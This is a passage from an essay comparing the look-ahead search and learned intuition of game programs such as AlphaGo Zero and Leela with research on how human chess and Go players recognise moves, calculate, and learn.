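Leela's internal look-ahead weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. The network can represent a few future moves, and perhaps two competing lines, but it uses the same 15 layers for easy and hard positions. A search can continue for as long as the budget allows, and on the forgotten puzzles this raised the share solved from about half to almost all.

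In AlphaGo Zero and Leela, all the search's evaluations of positions come from the network, except when a game is finished. The search is therefore not a separate System 2 that can check the network's output independently, and the difference in kind is between the network alone and the whole program while it searches.

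## Whether human players think and learn as the programs do

The comparison with dual-process psychology holds only if human players combine fast recognition with slow calculation, as the programs combine a network with a search, and if the calculation improves the recognition. Expert Iteration itself works whether or not people improve in this way. Most of the evidence on human players comes from chess, where Elo ratings measure skill and computers can judge every move.

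### How much of skill is fast recognition

If strong players mainly recognise good moves, they should play almost as well when they have to hurry. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. He performed at a rating of 2,646, compared with 2,750 in ordinary games. Gobet and Simon judged the loss small and concluded that recognition matters much more than look-ahead at this level. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, recount that critics thought the loss was large, because it would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th. His results also varied a lot from match to match. After adding four more matches, Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization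 in expert chess*, reported a median of 2,682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings, so the best players at slow chess are usually the best at fast chess too. Slow thinking could still add a great deal, because the order of the players could stay the same even if they all played much worse in blitz.

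Blitz is also a weak test because players still calculate in it. In a five-minute game, someone who plays 30 moves at two seconds each has 24 seconds left for each of the next ten. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Chang and Lane, who found that blitz players, especially strong ones, spend considerable time on selected moves.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) gave players much less time to calculate. They showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better, on a seven-point scale. The players ranged from candidate masters to the world elite, and eight had ratings above 2,700, a level only 39 people in the world had reached. The researchers measured how far each answer was from a chess program's evaluation. Skill explained 44% of the variance in this error, and stronger players took no longer to answer.

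This task is close to what a value network does. Five seconds may allow a little look-ahead, but this is still the best evidence that skilled players have something like a value network. One difference is that people made larger errors when there were more pieces on the board. Chassy and colleagues expected this because they think players build their view of a position from small familiar groups of pieces, which takes longer on a crowded board. A value network does the same amount of computation for every position.

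Other studies show that slow thinking matters to strong players too. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) examined games on an online server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. The researchers concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Part of the effect could simply be that fast games produce more accidents, such as losses on time.

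Vidulich and Tsang avoided this problem by judging the moves instead of the results. They compared 20 grandmasters in a normal tournament and a blitz tournament at the same event, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Average time per move fell from three minutes to 7.5 seconds in blitz. As measured by a chess program, the average move was 0.20 of a pawn worse than the best one available in the normal games and 0.38 worse in blitz. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

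They also studied seven world champions in 11 title matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Errors rose as the deadline approached and fell sharply after it. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, presumably because the champions moved quickly when the position was easy. The exception was the last five moves before the deadline, when they also had to hurry in difficult positions. A quick move is not always intuitive, though, because a player can think during the opponent's turn.

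Vidulich and Tsang also summarise a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, in which players thought aloud for five minutes about each position. The stronger group, with an average rating of 2,194, kept the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. The weaker group, with an average rating of 1,836, kept theirs in 50% of easy positions and 25% of difficult ones. In both groups the final choice was better than the first, especially in difficult positions. Chassy and colleagues point out that players often study a position for a couple of minutes before they mention any move. The first moves may therefore have already been the result of some deliberation, in which case the experiment understates how much slow thinking adds.

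Gobet accepts that players search, but disputes how much of their skill depends on it. Chabris and Hearst found that elite grandmasters made 5.02 serious blunders per 1,000 moves in normal games and 6.85, or 36.5% more, in games with about a sixth of the time. Gobet argues that if search were the key to skill, such a large cut in time should have raised blunders by more than that.

The Hex experiments give a reason to doubt this argument. Halving the number of simulations lowered the rating of plain tree search by only about 42 Elo points. If every halving had about the same effect, a sixfold cut would lower it by about 110 points, close to Kasparov's loss of 104. Hex and chess are different games, so the similarity is only suggestive. Still, a program with no learned intuition can lose little strength when its search is reduced, so a modest loss under time pressure is poor evidence that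 a player relies on recognition.

Gobet's theory of how recognition and search work together is close to AlphaGo's design. *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) proposes that players learn familiar patterns of pieces through practice and remember them along with typical moves and evaluations. The remembered moves make it easier to search deeply, and a player can use the remembered evaluations to decide when to stop. She recognizes patterns in each position she imagines as well as in the one on the board. AlphaGo's search uses its policy and value networks in much the same way.

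### How people search

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that even grandmasters rarely look at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. Gobet repeated part of this work with 48 Swiss players, who thought aloud for up to 30 minutes while choosing a move in one of de Groot's positions. The table shows the averages for each group of 12.

| Elo rating | Positions considered | Average depth in half-moves | First moves considered |
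|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200–2,450 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 2,000–2,200 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,800–2,000 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,600–1,800 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The groups did not differ reliably in how many positions they considered. The strongest players looked further ahead than the weakest and considered fewer first moves than players rated 1,800–2,000.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in self-play, about 28 times the number of positions that the strongest group of players mentioned. The simulations took 0.4 seconds, while those players took 11 minutes on average. Human search is therefore much smaller and slower, and depends even more on choosing the right moves to examine.

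Players can search more than the usual figure of under 100 positions. They may not mention everything they consider, and Gobet suspected that this position was too easy to make masters search far. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) report that players facing very complex positions sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies.

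*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used players' moves, instead of their spoken reports, to estimate how they search. In the game, two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. The study's model scores a position by counting simple patterns, explores the most promising lines first and occasionally overlooks a pattern, as a person might. Fitted to each player's moves, the model also predicted how long people thought and where they looked. This is good evidence that people search roughly as the model does.

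Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. Their weighting of the patterns did not improve, and it lowered their rating by about seven points. The 1,000 users of a mobile version also planned more deeply with experience. They started with less accurate weights than the laboratory group, and their weights did improve. Both groups played faster with experience, so slower play can't explain the deeper planning. The estimated depth of four to six moves depends on the model's rule for when to stop searching, but the increase with practice appeared under several versions of that rule.

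These results fit Expert Iteration only in part. The laboratory players improved without getting better at judging positions, which is one of the main things a value network learns to do. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice made people faster at recognising patterns, so they could evaluate more positions in the same time. Consistent with this, better players reconstructed the patterns that matter in the game more accurately in a memory test. AlphaGo Zero's network does not get faster with training, so it can deepen the search only by directing the same number of simulations to better moves.

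People seem to search very little when they reason about a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all of them unfamiliar variations on tic-tac-toe. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player. The researchers' best model simulates about six complete games, choosing each move by looking one step ahead. It explained 81% of the variance in people's estimates, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the answers. A model that looked about five steps ahead explained 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search explained 60%.

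The imagined games resemble the rollouts in early tree search, although a program plays thousands and chooses moves less carefully. Collins and colleagues think people do a scaled-down version of the computation in game programs. If so, human and machine search would differ partly in amount.

People also differ from AlphaGo Zero in how they divide their thinking time. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the moves Stockfish chose after a deep search and a shallow one. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search found a much better move, and this tendency was stronger in better players.

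AlphaGo Zero used the same number of simulations for every move in its training games, whether the choice was obvious or difficult. Human players are closer to the default-interventionist theory, because they think longer when doing so is likely to help. The fixed number of simulations was a design choice, however, and many chess programs have rules for deciding how long to search.

### How people learn

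Anthony and colleagues' argument also requires that slow analysis improves fast judgement. The evidence on practice is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) asked two samples of tournament players (239 and 180 people) how much time they had spent on various chess activities. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of serious solitary study in their first decade, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. The players estimated these hours from memory, and the link is only a correlation, so talented players may study more because they are already doing well.

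*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) has better data, from time-stamped records of 44,213 players on Chess.com. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the time spent. This supports the claim that only playing games is an inefficient way to learn. But players chose their own activities, so the data don't establish cause, and a higher rating may reflect better calculation as well as better intuition. A direct test would randomly assign players to slow analysis or more blitz, then measure how well they judge positions after seeing them for a few seconds.

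*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero. The grandmasters solved puzzles before and after learning the concepts. They solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept afterwards and improved on eight of the 13 concepts. Only a few grandmasters took part, and they may have improved because the exercise encouraged them to look for more unusual moves. Solving a puzzle can also involve calculation, so the gain was not necessarily in intuition.

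The study of chess openings, the first moves of a game, is the clearest human case of slow work becoming fast knowledge. Chassy and Gobet call this knowledge compiled search, because players can memorise the results of decades of analysis without repeating it. From 76,562 games, they estimated that masters know about 100,000 opening moves by heart. As in Expert Iteration, a search done once saves work later. But other people did most of the searching, and each memorised move applies to a single position, whereas a network must generalise to positions it has never seen.

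Learning from other people may be one reason humans need far fewer games than programs do. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, agree that people combine pattern recognition with planning, as AlphaGo does, but point out that AlphaGo had learned from at least 100 million games before it faced Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run in 2017 needed only 4.9 million, still nearly 100 times Lee's total. These counts leave out the many hours that professionals spend studying, but also all the searching that AlphaGo Zero did during its games.

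Lee came to Go with years of other experience and a brain shaped by evolution, so the comparison could be called unfair. Lake and colleagues agree that people start with much more, and argue that the programs lack exactly this. They think people build models of how things work and can reuse parts of them in new situations, which lets them learn from less data and adapt more flexibly. Experiments by Collins and colleagues support this view. People who had only read the rules of a new game already had reasonable expectations about it, while AlphaGo Zero's untrained network had no information about which moves were good.

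Ladders in Go show how much an explicit rule can help. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the defender extends the group each time to escape. This pattern continues diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole group, but if it first meets another of the defender's stones, the group usually escapes. A beginner who knows this can often predict the result by looking along the diagonal, without working through every move.

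Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised its developers. It had to learn from examples that a stone on one side of the board can decide a fight on the other. The 2016 version of AlphaGo had help because its developers had included a ladder check in its networks' input.

A teacher can explain ladders in a few sentences, and a student can use the explanation in her next game. AlphaGo Zero could not take such advice. Its search applied the rules of the game but no general principles of play, and its network changed only through training on games. Psychologists attribute the ability to follow explicit rules to System 2, and a human beginner can follow a rule that a teacher has explained, which neither part of the program could do.
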